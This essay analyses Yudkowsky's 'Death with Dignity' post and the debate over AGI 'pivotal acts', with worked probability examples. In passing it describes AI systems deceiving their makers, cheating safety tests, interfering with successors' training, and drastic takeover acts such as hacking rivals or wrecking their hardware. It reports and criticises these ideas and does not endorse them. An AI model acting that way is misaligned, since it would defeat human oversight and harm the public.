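Yudkowsky started from the failure of his own institute, MIRI, to solve alignment, the problem of making an AI pursue the goals its makers intend. He thought nobody else would solve it in time either. One of his examples was Chris Olah, who tries to work out what happens inside neural networks. Yudkowsky thought that, at best, Olah's methods would one day let someone warn a company's managers that their newest AI might be planning to deceive them. The managers would ask what to do, and nobody would know. They would then carry on, because the warning was uncertain and rivals were close behind. Even if DeepMind and Anthropic both held back, he thought, Facebook's researchers would destroy the world perhaps a year later.

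He still thought Olah's work was worth doing, because humanity would die with more dignity if someone had at least warned the managers than if nobody had seen the danger. If the pessimists were wrong in a way that made the problem easier, people who had prepared would also be better placed to take advantage of it. He told readers not to count on such a mistake, because an engineer who has misunderstood rockets usually gets an early explosion and seldom a rocket that needs half the fuel.

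When an imagined questioner asks whether dying with dignity means accepting death, Yudkowsky says no, since giving up would hardly improve the odds of survival. He did let himself work less hard than before, because he had partly burned himself out in earlier years, when the chances looked better.

The date left many readers unsure how much of this he meant. His headline announced death with dignity as MIRI's new strategy. At the end, the questioner asks whether the post is an April Fools' joke. Yudkowsky answers "Why, of course!" and then tells the questioner to decide what to believe by figuring out what is true. Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, explained in a comment that only the headline and the April Fools' answer were jokes. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares endorsed his comment.

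Bensinger added that MIRI had not given up and did not require its researchers to think in terms of dignity. They didn't all share Yudkowsky's pessimism. In a survey the year before, five of them put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%.

### Measuring dignity in bits

Yudkowsky's unit of dignity is a change in humanity's log odds of survival. If $p$ is the probability of survival, the odds are $p/(1-p)$, and the log odds in bits are

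$$L(p)=\log_2\frac{p}{1-p}$$

An action that adds one bit doubles the odds of survival and earns one dignity point. If the probability of survival is 0.1%, the odds are 1 to 999, and one more bit makes them 2 to 999, or about 0.2%. If the probability is 50%, the odds are 1 to 1, and one more bit makes them 2 to 1, or 67%. Both actions earn one dignity point, although the second adds 167 times as much to the probability.

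A graph of probability against log odds is S-shaped, nearly flat at the bottom and steepest at 50%. Someone who thinks humanity's chance of survival is near the bottom, and who looks only at the probability, will see almost no result from even a brilliant project, because the chance rounds to 0% both before and after. If she measures log odds in bits, she can see that the project added one bit, which means it doubled the odds of survival.

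Bits from different projects also add up. Ten projects that each doubled the odds would take survival from 0.1% to about 51%, and the tenth alone would add 17 percentage points. One reader objected that anybody who really expects ten doublings should already put survival at about 51%. That is correct, but the first project still matters. If the other nine are going to happen anyway, it raises the chance of survival from 34% to 51%. If none of the others will happen, it adds only 0.1 percentage points. Someone who thinks in probabilities gets the right answer in both cases if she can forecast what everyone else will do, but she doesn't need that forecast to see that the project helps if she counts bits instead.

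If a person knows how each option would change the overall probability of survival, counting bits makes no difference to her choice. Log odds rise whenever probability rises, so the option with the highest log odds also has the highest probability.

In that case, the dignity rule leads to almost the same decisions as "maxipok", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's rule of maximising the probability of an "OK" outcome, meaning one that avoids existential catastrophe. The two rules could differ on a permanent worldwide tyranny, which humanity might survive but which most people who use maxipok would count as a catastrophe.

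One reader took Yudkowsky's rule to be maxipok with warnings added. On this reading, the chance of success starts very low, and wishful thinking produces most plans that seem to offer a small but attractive chance, such as starting a third world war for a supposed 2% chance of aligning AI. But some steps that can't succeed alone could help a later plan succeed. For example, electing a president who reasons well wouldn't solve the problem, though it would make a warning from a modern Einstein more likely to get a proper hearing.

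### When log odds and probability disagree

The two measures can favour different projects when a person is unsure which model of the world is right. Suppose a funder gives 90% credence to a gloomy model, in which the chance of survival is 0.1%, and 10% to a hopeful one, in which it is 50%. Project A would add one bit if the gloomy model is right and nothing if the hopeful one is. Project B would add 0.2 bits if the hopeful model is right and nothing otherwise. Their average gains in log odds are

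$$A:\ 0.9\times 1=0.9\text{ bits},\qquad B:\ 0.1\times 0.2=0.02\text{ bits}$$

Project A looks 45 times better. But one bit takes 0.1% only to 0.2%, while 0.2 bits take 50% to 53.5%. The average gains in the probability of survival, in percentage points, are therefore

$$A:\ 0.9\times 0.1=0.09,\qquad B:\ 0.1\times 3.5=0.35$$

On this measure Project B is nearly four times better, and maxipok would choose it.

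The disagreement comes from converting to log odds before averaging. The funder's overall probability of survival is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50%, or 5.09%. If she works that out first and then counts bits, she also prefers Project B.

| Measure | Project A | Project B |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the log-odds gains in the two models | 0.9 bits | 0.02 bits |
| Gain in overall probability of survival | 0.09 percentage points | 0.35 percentage points |
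| Gain in the log odds of that overall probability | 0.03 bits | 0.10 bits |

Project B does more for survival if the hopeful model has more than about a 3% chance of being right, but average log odds would favour Project A until that chance passed 83%.

Averaging log odds can also make ignorance look valuable. A commenter on the post imagined that the chance of survival is either 0.1% or 1%, with each equally likely. The overall probability is 0.55%, which is −7.5 bits. If someone learns which figure is right, her log odds will be either −10.0 or −6.6, an average of −8.3, so she loses 0.8 dignity points on average. Learning the figure doesn't change the chance of survival, but someone who maximised average log odds would give something up to avoid learning it, even though the rule's inventor cares a great deal about facing reality.

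One reply defended log odds by comparing them to a gambler's money. A gambler who expects many more bets shouldn't stake everything on a 51% chance of doubling his money, because one loss would leave him with nothing to bet. Bankman-Fried was willing to consider such a bet with the Earth at stake. If the gambler instead maximises the average logarithm of his money, he stakes 2% of it each time and can keep playing. Someone who expects many more chances to improve humanity's odds might pursue small, lasting gains for a similar reason.

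This explains why a person might prefer steady progress to one big gamble, but it doesn't justify choosing Project A. The gambler's rule works because good and bad luck balance out over many bets. But whichever model of AI risk is right, it will be right for every decision the funder makes, so the funder can't expect the gloomy and hopeful cases to balance out.

Yudkowsky doesn't seem to apply the average literally either. He says he worked hardest when survival seemed around 50% likely, because the curve was steeper there and effort counted for more. If he had cared only about bits, a bit at 0.1% would have been worth just as much. The rule makes most sense if the probability of survival is the standard and dignity is only a decision procedure. A funder who has estimates for Projects A and B should compare the probabilities.

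Yudkowsky might say that real projects seldom divide as neatly as A and B, because he thinks the people who work seriously on the gloomy version of the problem will also be the ones ready if something turns out to be easier. Where that is true, a project like A also helps under the hopeful model, though someone still has to check whether it does.

### Acting as if a convenient assumption were true

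Suppose a researcher has a scheme that can work only if some unlikely assumption is true. She reasons that if it is false, everyone will die anyway, so she might as well act as though it were true. With $S$ for survival, $a$ for her action and $H$ for the assumption, the chance of survival is

$$P(S\mid a)=P(H)\,P(S\mid a,H)+P(\text{not }H)\,P(S\mid a,\text{not }H)$$

Her argument is valid if the last term is the same whatever she does, because she can then ignore it. Yudkowsky thinks it rarely is, because humanity might get another chance she hasn't imagined, and her scheme could ruin that chance by using up money, talented people or public trust.

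For example, suppose the assumption has a 5% chance of being true, and the scheme would then raise the chance of survival by 20 percentage points. That is an average gain of one point. If the assumption is false, the scheme wastes resources that would otherwise have added two points, an average loss of 0.95 × 2 = 1.9 points. On average, the scheme does net harm, even though it would help a lot if her assumption were true.

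Yudkowsky also notes that people rarely make only one such assumption. Each time they learn something that would doom their plan, they assume it is false and carry on. If they make four independent assumptions, each with a 30% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%. He says most people don't keep count. If there were a good argument for risking everything on an improbable assumption, it would justify doing so only once.

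This need not rule out work that depends on other people succeeding. Jeffrey Ladish, in *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, distinguishes comfortable improbabilities from things that have to work if humanity is to avoid extinction. He expects any successful plan to need several things to go right, and thinks it is reasonable to work on one of them while doubting that the rest will come together in time.

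This is because, if survival requires the same four things, each with a 30% chance, a researcher who raises one of them to 60% doubles the chance of survival, from 0.8% to 1.6%, without believing anything false. A colleague who assumes that all four will happen has no reason to work on any of them.

Yudkowsky thinks people also overrate their clever schemes. Nobody has built an AGI before, nobody can test one fully before relying on it, and parts of the system may work against the safeguards, as attackers do in computer security. Under these conditions, he says, a scheme that seems to have a 40% chance of working actually has a 0% chance. Even one that he thought should definitely work might have a 50% chance.

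These figures are rough, but the same discount fits both. If "definitely" means 99%, or odds of 99 to 1, he divides the odds by 99 to reach 50%. Dividing the odds of a 40% scheme by 99 leaves a chance of about 0.7%, which he could fairly round to zero. In effect, he subtracts 6.6 bits from the log-odds of every estimate.

That is a much larger correction than halving an estimate, which was right for the ten projects with equal spread and error. He gives no record of past schemes to support it. It also wouldn't help anyone choose between two untested schemes, because it leaves their order unchanged. It favours things people already know how to do, such as training researchers or telling officials about the risk, over inventions that have to work the first time.

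The rule allows some long shots. When a reader asked about desperate plans that people had dismissed as too risky, the reply was to ask what would happen if they failed. Someone else suggested trying to win an election in one or two small districts, which would take four months at most. It probably wouldn't work, but a failed campaign for a minor office would do little harm to anything else, so the last term of the formula would hardly change.

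### Lying to gain support

Yudkowsky's imagined questioner also asks why people who expect disaster shouldn't lie about it. They could keep the public calm, or exaggerate the hope of success to attract money and use it well if a real chance appeared. He answers that if good people lied, nobody could learn anything from what they said.

Suppose a politician thinks there is a 10% chance that some danger is real. An honest campaigner would warn her about it 90% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it weren't, so his warning raises her estimate to

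$$\frac{0.9\times 0.1}{0.9\times 0.1+0.1\times 0.9}=50\%$$

If she knows that he would give the warning 90% of the time whether or not it was true, because warnings bring in donations, her estimate stays at 10%, so he can't warn her effectively even when he is telling the truth.

Lies are also hardest to undo if a real chance of survival appears, because people will then have to agree quickly on what is true and what to do. Those who have been lied to for years will have no reason to believe the people who lied to them. Similarly, Yudkowsky advises against wailing about doom in public because others would come to associate belief in the danger with people who can't control their emotions.

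He didn't think people should keep quiet, though. He had tried for some time to avoid causing panic and didn't think it had helped. He expected that if humanity survived, it would be partly because people had talked openly about the danger, even though some listeners might react badly. The attack on Altman's home four years later, whatever its cause, is the kind of reaction his questioner was worried about.

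The ending of the post doesn't fit this advice very well. Yudkowsky tells readers not to comfort people with falsehoods, and then comforts the frightened ones by telling them he was joking. He wanted to give them a way to stop thinking about a subject they couldn't bear, and he left enough hints for a careful reader to realise he was serious. But a colleague still had to write a long comment to establish what he meant.

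### Breaking ethical rules for a small gain

One commenter was willing to do much worse than lie. He argued that people should break ethical rules for even a one-in-100,000 improvement in the odds, because dignity exists only in human minds and won't matter once they are gone. Readers discussed spreading mass propaganda, setting back the world's computer hardware, and pairing researchers so that one would control an electrode in the other's brain while both had free access to methamphetamine and LSD.

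Acting on such a small number isn't absurd in itself, since one chance in 100,000 of saving eight billion people is worth 80,000 lives on average. The weak point is the estimate. Another reader replied that people are usually wrong about gains of this size and often think a scheme will help when it does harm.

The correction for the optimizer's curse shows how easily that happens. One chance in 100,000 is 0.001 percentage points. Suppose that schemes of this kind lower the chance of survival by 0.01 points on average, and that the commenter's estimates are reliable enough to deserve half the weight. His corrected estimate is

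$$-0.01+\tfrac12\,(0.001+0.01)=-0.0045\text{ points}$$

The scheme now has a negative expected value. The figure of −0.01 is invented, and he could dispute it. But with half weight on his own estimate, the expected value is negative whenever such schemes do more than 0.001 points of harm on average, and he would need remarkable evidence to show that they don't.

A third commenter suspected that people who talk about unintended consequences are sometimes uncomfortable with breaking rules, and look for side effects only until they have enough to justify refusing. This probably happens. The remedy is to look for indirect benefits as carefully as for indirect harms, but with a supposed gain of one in 100,000, nobody could look carefully enough to be confident whether the net effect would be good or bad.

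Yudkowsky has a different argument, which doesn't depend on the size of the error. He doesn't believe any extreme, unethical act would save the world, so he sees no reason to sacrifice his principles and then die anyway. He writes, "My ethics aren't for sale at the price point of failure." This, he says, makes him a relatively safe person to be near when everything seems lost.

The argument is persuasive to someone who has no hope, but it gets weaker as her hopes rise. A person who thinks that stealing an AI company's secrets would raise the chance of survival from 1% to 30% doesn't think she is giving up her ethics only to fail. Yudkowsky concedes that there might be something to argue about if the world were actually going to be saved. She should still refrain, because theft damages trust and a high proportion of apparent exceptions are mistakes. Both reasons apply whatever the odds, as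 does his advice that people who fail his bank-robbery test should stop calculating.

### Does the idea help people keep going?

According to one reader's summary of the rule, someone who wants humanity to survive but can't see any plan with a decent chance often does nothing. She could try to change her psychology, which is very hard. She could persuade herself that some plan will probably work, but her other beliefs depend on that one, so the mistake would spread to her forecasts and decisions. Yudkowsky's solution is for her to keep her beliefs and change her goal from survival to improving the odds of it. The reader thought this would distort her choices less than false hope would. It can still distort them, as it does for a funder who picks Project A because it earns more dignity points.

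Many people disliked the idea at once. One commenter said that whatever the odds, trying to help humanity die with dignity felt like giving up, and he didn't think he would fight nearly as hard for it. Another doubted that most people could keep fighting if they saw almost no chance of success. Others reacted the opposite way. One said the post had finally convinced him to work on alignment himself, because he realised he couldn't just leave it to the experts. Another thought that the prospect of dying soon, along with her family and friends, might motivate her more than a comfortable job did.

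Ladish found the phrase "death with dignity" depressing. When he searched for it online, the first results were about terminally ill patients who choose to end their lives. He prefers "play to your outs", an expression from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player's outs are the cards that could still save her when she is losing badly, and she plays to them by making moves that will win if she draws one. Ladish considers this the same strategy as Yudkowsky's, but he thinks the name makes people imagine someone alert and engaged rather than a patient who has stopped fighting.

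The card game is an imperfect model, though, because the player risks only her own chances. Suppose she will lose next turn unless she draws one of two winning cards from the 40 left in her deck, which gives her a 5% chance. She is right to act as if this unlikely draw will happen and sacrifice everything else to be ready for it, because she loses without it anyway and a narrow defeat is no better than a heavy one. The researcher with the clever scheme thinks she is in the same position, but she can also spoil the chances of everyone else who is trying to prevent a catastrophe.

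Ladish recognises this danger. He says nobody can just wait for a particular card, and that people without a real out should spend their time looking for one, perhaps by finding talented researchers or ways to slow the race between companies. He adds that most crazy or violent plans are stupid and unlikely to work. A reader who remembers only the name could miss these warnings. But a player looking for positions she can still win would favour Project B, so his version is a better guide to that choice than average log odds.

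Nobody seems to have tested whether either phrase helps people keep working. One commenter claimed that people with accurate beliefs and positive attitudes do better than those with accurate beliefs and negative ones, but cited no study. We can't tell from the comments, because anyone the post discouraged enough to leave the field probably didn't stay to comment. It wouldn't be difficult to give new researchers one version or the other at random and count how many were still working on AI risk a year later. Until someone does, the best advice may be one reader's suggestion to try different attitudes and keep whichever one works.

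Most people in the field may not need either of them. In a February 2026 survey of 59 leaders and prominent thinkers who work on existential risk and AI safety, the median estimate was a 25% chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. That leaves a 75% chance of avoiding both, and one bit would raise it to 86%. Someone who believes these figures doesn't need a special unit to see that her work might matter.

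### What MIRI did next

MIRI was already looking for a new plan before the post. In December 2020 Soares wrote that the research programme MIRI had begun in 2017 had largely failed. The institute had also reversed course once before. Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because they assumed that a more intelligent being would be more moral. Yudkowsky decided that this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to making such an AI safe.

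In a 2024 strategy update, Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, said that MIRI now put policy and public communication ahead of research. It wanted the major governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. If they weren't ready for that, it wanted them to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to shut down dangerous projects later. Bourgon thought these efforts were very unlikely to save humanity, but more likely to than any other plan he knew of.

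MIRI had lost more hope in technical solutions but gained some in politics. Yudkowsky had predicted in 2022 that nobody would listen to the warnings in the end. The next year, the heads of DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Chuck Schumer, the US Senate majority leader, opened a forum on AI by asking the guests for their probability of doom. Bourgon admitted that at the start of that year MIRI would not have predicted so much interest.

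So the 2022 post was too pessimistic about at least one thing. When public opinion unexpectedly changed in a way that made the problem easier, MIRI noticed and moved to take advantage of it, much as the post recommends. Bourgon also repeated the advice not to give up and not to pile up optimistic assumptions. This is weak evidence for the rule, since people who had never heard of dignity points also noticed the change and began to campaign.

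A dissenting note in the update argued that research was still MIRI's greater strength in the longer term. One reader feared that the new plan would gain MIRI little political influence and put people off technical work, making it another example of backfire.

MIRI has kept to the plan since then. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) argued that a sufficiently aggressive policy response could avert catastrophe. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which MIRI (2025) says became a New York Times bestseller. Two months later, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) set out a draft of the kind of treaty MIRI wants. According to its *Research*, MIRI now focuses on trying to halt the development of increasingly general AI through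 discussions with policymakers.

The tone has changed more than the estimates. In a post for the first anniversary of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) gave away 1,000 copies to celebrate "still being alive and fighting". Mint's *Why AI safety expert Nate Soares stopped saving for retirement* reports that Soares still puts the chance that AI causes human extinction within ten years above 50%, and that he hasn't paid into his retirement account for a decade. But he told his interviewer that he doesn't think extinction is inevitable. If he means only a little above 50%, his estimate is near the steepest part of the curve, where Yudkowsky thought it made sense to work hardest. "Above 50%" could also mean 95%, in which case one bit would add about five percentage points to the chance of survival instead of 17.

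A campaign for a treaty depends on people believing the campaigners, and the 2022 joke somewhat damaged MIRI's credibility. One reader of the 2024 update welcomed the new strategy as an improvement on a "deceptively dignified" resignation to death. He apologised a few days later for being nasty, but left the comment up because more readers had agreed with it than disagreed, and he thought MIRI should know that. Another reader replied that the 2022 post was needlessly confusing but not dishonest, and that most people he talked to found MIRI candid, whether or not they agreed with it.

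## What is a pivotal act, and why do some hold that one is needed?

In June 2022, two months after his post about dignity, Yudkowsky argued that whoever first built AGI would have to carry out a pivotal act, a single action by one actor large enough to move humanity off a path to AI catastrophe. If he was right, following a rule against taking drastic action alone would lead to extinction. The treaty MIRI now campaigns for is a much more cooperative approach, since many governments would have to agree to it.

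### How the meaning narrowed

The term "pivotal act" comes from Arbital, a website of explanatory articles where Yudkowsky set out many of his ideas about AI. At first "pivotal" covered any event that would make a large difference a billion years later, so building an AI that killed everyone would have counted. In November 2021 an editor checked with Yudkowsky and changed the page to match what researchers had come to mean. The page's definition now covers only events that settle the outcome in humanity's favour or drastically raise the chance of that.

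Yudkowsky made "pivotal act" a "guarded term", one that people should resist stretching, because he worried that researchers who want funding for easier problems would stretch it to cover their work. Someone studying whether self-driving lorries cause unemployment could argue that unemployment slows growth, that slow growth makes countries more hostile, and that hostility makes an AI arms race harder to prevent. Each link may be real, but the research is only one small influence among thousands on relations between countries.

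Arbital illustrates the threshold with a deck of cards, which someone deals until an ace appears. Red aces are superintelligent AIs that turn out well, and black aces are fatal ones. A card that changed the share of red aces from 10% to 90% would be pivotal. One that raised the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% would be highly desirable but not pivotal. In bits, the two cards are worth

$$\log_2\frac{0.9}{0.1}-\log_2\frac{0.1}{0.9}\approx 6.3,\qquad \log_2\frac{0.51}{0.49}\approx 0.058$$

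About 110 independent improvements of the smaller size would therefore do as much as the pivotal card, and much of the dispute is about whether people could find that many in time.

Under this definition, a pivotal act need not attack anyone or be the work of a single actor. Arbital's examples of possible pivotal acts include making some people significantly smarter than anyone alive today, and a world government that closely monitored dangerous technologies is a borderline case. Many people now use the term more narrowly, to mean shutting down every rival AI project, a usage that spread through conversation. *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* suggests that most people picked up the term from context without reading the definition. It describes first hearing the term discussed in 2020 and seeing it catch on after MIRI released a series of conversations in 2021.

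### The argument in four steps

Yudkowsky's case for a pivotal act is spread over several entries in *AGI Ruin* (2022), his list of reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone. It goes roughly like this:

1. Above some level of ability, an AGI will kill everyone unless its makers have aligned it. They have to get this right on the first try, because nobody would survive a failure.
2. One careful project doesn't stop a careless one. The necessary chips are everywhere and the methods keep improving, so two years after the leading project can destroy the world, five others can too.
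3. Something therefore has to prevent every other project from building an unaligned AGI.
4. No AI weak enough to be safe is strong enough to do that.

He concludes that the first builders must align an AI capable of killing everyone and use it to stop other builders while there are still few of them.

For step 4, Yudkowsky points out that people can't stop every AI project today, because their opponents are about as capable as they are. An AI that could do so would have to do things its makers couldn't have worked out, and he thinks no such AI is safe merely because it is weak. He says a sponge is perfectly safe, but building one won't stop a rival from destroying the world six months later. He expects gentler proposals, such as using AI to improve public debate, to fail for the same reason.

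His usual example of a pivotal act is to "burn all GPUs", the chips that most AI models run on. He doesn't advocate it, and calls it a mild overestimate of the power a pivotal act requires. He chose it because he thinks every known pivotal act is too shocking for respectable discussion, and if someone objects to this one, he can honestly answer that he wouldn't do it. He also uses it to test proposals for aligning AI, by asking whether they could align a system powerful enough for such a task.

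The example shows the scale of a pivotal act, but the argument is hard to check because Yudkowsky has referred to "the least difficult pivotal act" he can see without naming it in that discussion. If the easiest act needs far less power than his example, a weaker and safer AI might manage it, and step 4 would fail. He has also admitted that he doesn't know how any group would get into a position to carry out a pivotal act, even with an aligned AI. He didn't expect the owners of the leading companies or their governments to go along with it knowingly.

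### Is AI an exception to the usual advice?

One critic wanted people to stop using the term "pivotal act", arguing that it encourages heroic plans and that complex systems mostly don't become safe through heroism. Engineers make a nuclear power plant safe by adding many layers of protection, so that one failure doesn't cause the next. He challenged readers to name any pivotal acts in the past three billion years.

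Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that such maxims are too general to settle the question. If humanity faced the one situation that did need a drastic act, he argued, people who relied on a maxim about complex systems would not recognise it and would die. He gave little weight to the lack of past examples, because AGI is new and its effects depend on facts about computer science and the engineers who build it.

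Bensinger is right that nobody can tell from a maxim whether this case is the exception. But everyone who wrongly thinks their own case is exceptional could give the same reply, so the maxim is still useful as a starting probability, which the specific evidence about AI can raise or lower.

The critic answered that he had never denied that heroism sometimes works, and that someone who stormed the control room at Chernobyl, for example, could have prevented the disaster. He thought a deliberately planned pivotal act had perhaps a 2 to 5% chance of being the solution, whereas Bensinger thought most of humanity's hope lay in one. Bensinger added that even a 10% chance of needing one would be reason enough to discuss the options openly.

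He preferred a less violent example than burning GPUs. An aligned AGI would help its makers create software copies of human brains, and they would then run thousands of copies of the best thinkers at high speed. The copies could monitor AGI projects around the world and intervene locally before anything dangerous happened. In Arbital's version, fifty copied researchers run 10,000 times faster than normal, so each would have about 190 years to think in a week.

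This would destroy much less, but its makers would still need to trust a very powerful AGI to copy the brains faithfully. Everyone else would have to trust the people who chose which thinkers to copy, since those thinkers could overrule any company or government they judged dangerous.

### How pessimism changes the answer

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pivotal act has a 10% chance of working. If it works, humanity has a 90% chance of survival, and if it fails, everyone dies. Attempting it therefore gives humanity a 9% chance of survival (0.1 × 0.9). That is better than a 5% chance without the attempt, but much worse than a 20% chance without it.

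| Chance that the act works | Survival if someone attempts it | Baseline of 5% | Baseline of 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2.7% | Act is worse | Act is worse |
| 10% | 9% | Act is better | Act is worse |
| 25% | 22.5% | Act is better | Act is better |

Two people can therefore agree about what the act would do and still disagree about whether to attempt it. On these figures, the act needs a 5.6% chance of working to match the 5% baseline and a 22% chance to match the 20% baseline. Someone who accepts the 75% chance of avoiding catastrophe from the February 2026 survey of people in the field would need the act to have an 83% chance of working.

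The pessimist has to estimate both the baseline and the act's chance of working, and a small mistake can reverse her decision. If she goes ahead thinking the act has a 10% chance of working and the true figure is 3%, she cuts humanity's chance of survival from 5% to 2.7%. Yudkowsky's own discount for untested schemes would reduce a 10% estimate to about 0.1%.

It also matters what happens after a failure. If $q$ is the chance that the act works and $s$ is the chance of survival when it fails, then

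$$P(\text{survival})=0.9\,q+(1-q)\,s$$

With $q$ at 3% and a baseline of 5%, the attempt is still worthwhile if $s$ is above about 2.4%, so it could be worth making even if failure would halve the chance of survival. But an act that relies on a powerful AGI can fail because the AGI was never aligned, in which case $s$ is zero by step 1.

Pessimism about alignment therefore counts against the act as well as in favour of it. Someone who thinks nobody can align a powerful AGI in time will see poor prospects without the act, but should also expect the AGI that performs it to kill everyone. The argument works best for someone who thinks a careful project has a fair chance of aligning its AGI and that a careless rival would almost certainly destroy the world afterwards.

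Bensinger compared a pivotal act to the only key that will open a particular lock, and rejected the idea that it is a desperate gamble. On that view the baseline is close to zero, so the case for a pivotal act depends on whether the four steps rule out every alternative.

### Do the four steps hold?

Rohin Shah, who leads work on AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, doubts part of step 1. He told Wiblin that there is no particularly compelling argument that AI systems will end up with catastrophically wrong goals by default, though he finds it plausible enough to justify a lot of work. If Shah is right, a careless project might build an AGI that doesn't kill anyone, so preventing every careless project would be less urgent.

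Even people who think misalignment is likely may expect more warning than Yudkowsky does. *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, by a writer called lc, notes that the sudden jump in ability Yudkowsky expected hadn't come by spring 2026, although AI companies were already using their models heavily in research. A commenter replied that danger can rise suddenly even when ability rises steadily. Each new model might seem harmless until one was just capable enough to cheat its safety tests and interfere with the training of its successors. Four years of gradual progress can't rule this out, but researchers have had many models to study before the first dangerous one.

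Researchers disagree about Step 2. *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022) collects eight team members' views on Yudkowsky's list, and whether the world could cooperate to avoid AGI was among the most controversial points. One member thought worldwide cooperation would be very difficult, but that an agreement among Western AI companies might be enough, or might at least buy time. *Have we already lost?* (2026) argues that probably no major actor would knowingly launch a misaligned superintelligence, and that most would oppose it. But Step 2 would still hold if just one company wrongly believed its system was safe.

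Most of the DeepMind team accepted something like step 3. They thought the period of acute risk had to end, but they objected to the assumption that a few people would end it with one unilateral action. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) also argued that no particular act has to be pivotal. In his view, aligned AI systems could speed up alignment research, demonstrate the danger convincingly, and take up the opportunities that an unaligned AI would otherwise use to grow. Critch uses the term "pivotal process" for ending the period of acute risk through many actions by many institutions.

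Yudkowsky would answer that all this help still has to stop the last careless project. He may be right, but step 3 is only the claim that something must stop it. The conclusion that a single act is needed also depends on step 4 and on the further assumption that the world won't cooperate.

Step 4 depends on whether AI becomes useful enough to end the danger before it becomes dangerous itself. Christiano expected AI to speed up alignment research considerably before it could cause a catastrophe, partly because checking a good idea is usually much easier than having it. The 2026 evidence partly supports him. According to lc, companies can already train models to spot cheating by other models and to check whether they describe their own actions accurately. lc also says that models are far better than he is at finding security flaws, but that he could understand nearly everything they do if they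 explained it.

Commenters on the review answered that companies have made models much better at writing software than at the conceptual research needed to align a superintelligence. If that continues, AI will help build the dangerous system before it helps make that system safe. Gradual progress alone doesn't refute step 4 either, since AI could still become dangerous before it becomes useful enough.

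Yudkowsky's claim that "There are no pivotal weak acts" rests partly on people having looked for one and failed. That is some evidence, but few people had looked, and they were looking for an AI that could stop everyone else by itself. An AI that only helped governments check whether others were keeping an agreement could be much weaker.

If steps 1, 2 and 4 are independent and each has an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is only about 51%. Yudkowsky warns optimists about relying on several assumptions at once, and the warning also applies to his own argument.

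### How much time would it buy?

Thomas Cederborg raised a different problem in October 2024. Even if an AI safely shuts down every competing project, pressure from within the group that controls it, or from the public that group answers to, might still force a quick decision about what a more powerful AI should aim for. In one of his scenarios, a worldwide electorate has to choose quickly between proposals, one of which has an unnoticed flaw. If that proposal won, humanity would contentedly die out over a few dozen generations.

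One reader objected that, by definition, an act that doesn't buy ample time isn't pivotal. Another pointed to Arbital's example of copied researchers, which counts as a pivotal act even though the researchers might still fail to solve alignment. The first reader agreed, but Cederborg still changed his title because he didn't want to imply that the shutdown was necessarily good.

No definition would help the person who has to decide, because she can only choose to attempt an act and may not know beforehand whether it will be pivotal. If an act had a 10% chance of working, and the rushed decision after a success lowered the chance of survival from 90% to 40%, the overall chance of survival would be 4%, below even the 5% baseline. Yudkowsky doesn't expect anyone to solve alignment within a few years, so the act would also have to hold rivals back for longer than that.

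### What has changed by 2026

In 2022 Yudkowsky described a leading project with about two years before others caught up. By 2026 several companies had models of similar ability. A shorter lead strengthens step 2, because a careful leader has less time before someone careless catches up. It also makes the pivotal act less likely to work. A company with a three-month lead would have only three months to align its AGI, check the result and use it, and that haste could easily cut a 10% chance of success to 3%.

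Governments are another obstacle. An AI company powerful enough to restrict everyone's computers could also dictate a new world order, and Christiano expected existing states to correctly see this as a threat to their existence. He thought Yudkowsky greatly underestimated how effectively they would respond. A US government that won't accept a pause because it fears China is unlikely to let a company take control of both countries' AI projects.

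lc argues that governments could also block the development of advanced AI themselves for more than two years if they were serious about it, because training the leading models now takes far more computing power and the cooperation of hundreds of thousands of people. He cites Yudkowsky and Soares's own 2025 book as evidence. A commenter defended the original claim that restraint by powerful actors only delays AGI, because someone in a small country will eventually have enough chips. But *AGI Ruin* allowed for one exception, a complete worldwide halt to progress in both hardware and software. MIRI's treaty is an attempt to get close to such a halt.

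Christiano had already made this comparison in 2022. He thought such a policy would be an unusual success by historical standards, but still much more likely than Yudkowsky estimated survival to be. Anyone who agrees should include the treaty's chance of success in the baseline, and even a 10% baseline beats the act in the example above.

Bensinger later reached a similar conclusion for a more pessimistic reason. He decided that alignment was too hard for humanity to rely on an aligned AI to prevent extinction, and that people should instead slow AI down and work on making humans more intelligent. Another participant agreed, but would consider less consensual options if that failed. Someone pointed out in reply that by the time people are sure the peaceful plan has failed, it will probably be too late to start on a pivotal act.

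## Does planning a pivotal act increase the danger?

Anyone who wants a pivotal act ready in case the peaceful plan fails must start preparing long before they know whether they will need it. In two posts in 2022, Critch argued that this preparation does harm even if nobody ever carries out the act. He was writing about one kind of act, in which a company uses its AGI to force every other AGI project to close. The company might hack its competitors and destroy their data, send out tiny robots to find and wreck their hardware, or flood the media with campaigns to get them shut down by law. It could also show that it was able to do these things and threaten to do them.

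### How the plan affects a company and its rivals

A company planning a pivotal act needs staff who are hostile to the rest of the world, or who will at least tolerate that hostility. Critch expected such people to be bad at cooperating in good faith, so other institutions would stop wanting to work with them. He also expected them to fall out with each other. As the company grew, its employees would no longer all know each other, and some would leave for rivals. New recruits would sometimes express opinions common outside the company, and their colleagues might suspect them of planning to betray the project. If the company did build something powerful, its staff would feel pressure to use it before competitors could stop them or defend themselves.

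Departing employees would also carry news of the plan to other companies. Those companies would fear for their property and even their physical safety, since an attack on hardware can go wrong and hurt people nearby. That would give them a reason to build AGI first and spend less time making it safe. In his second post, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch adds that a chief executive should be nervous about hiring people willing to invade other companies for the greater good, because such an employee might one day leave with a memory stick and try to use an AGI against the company.

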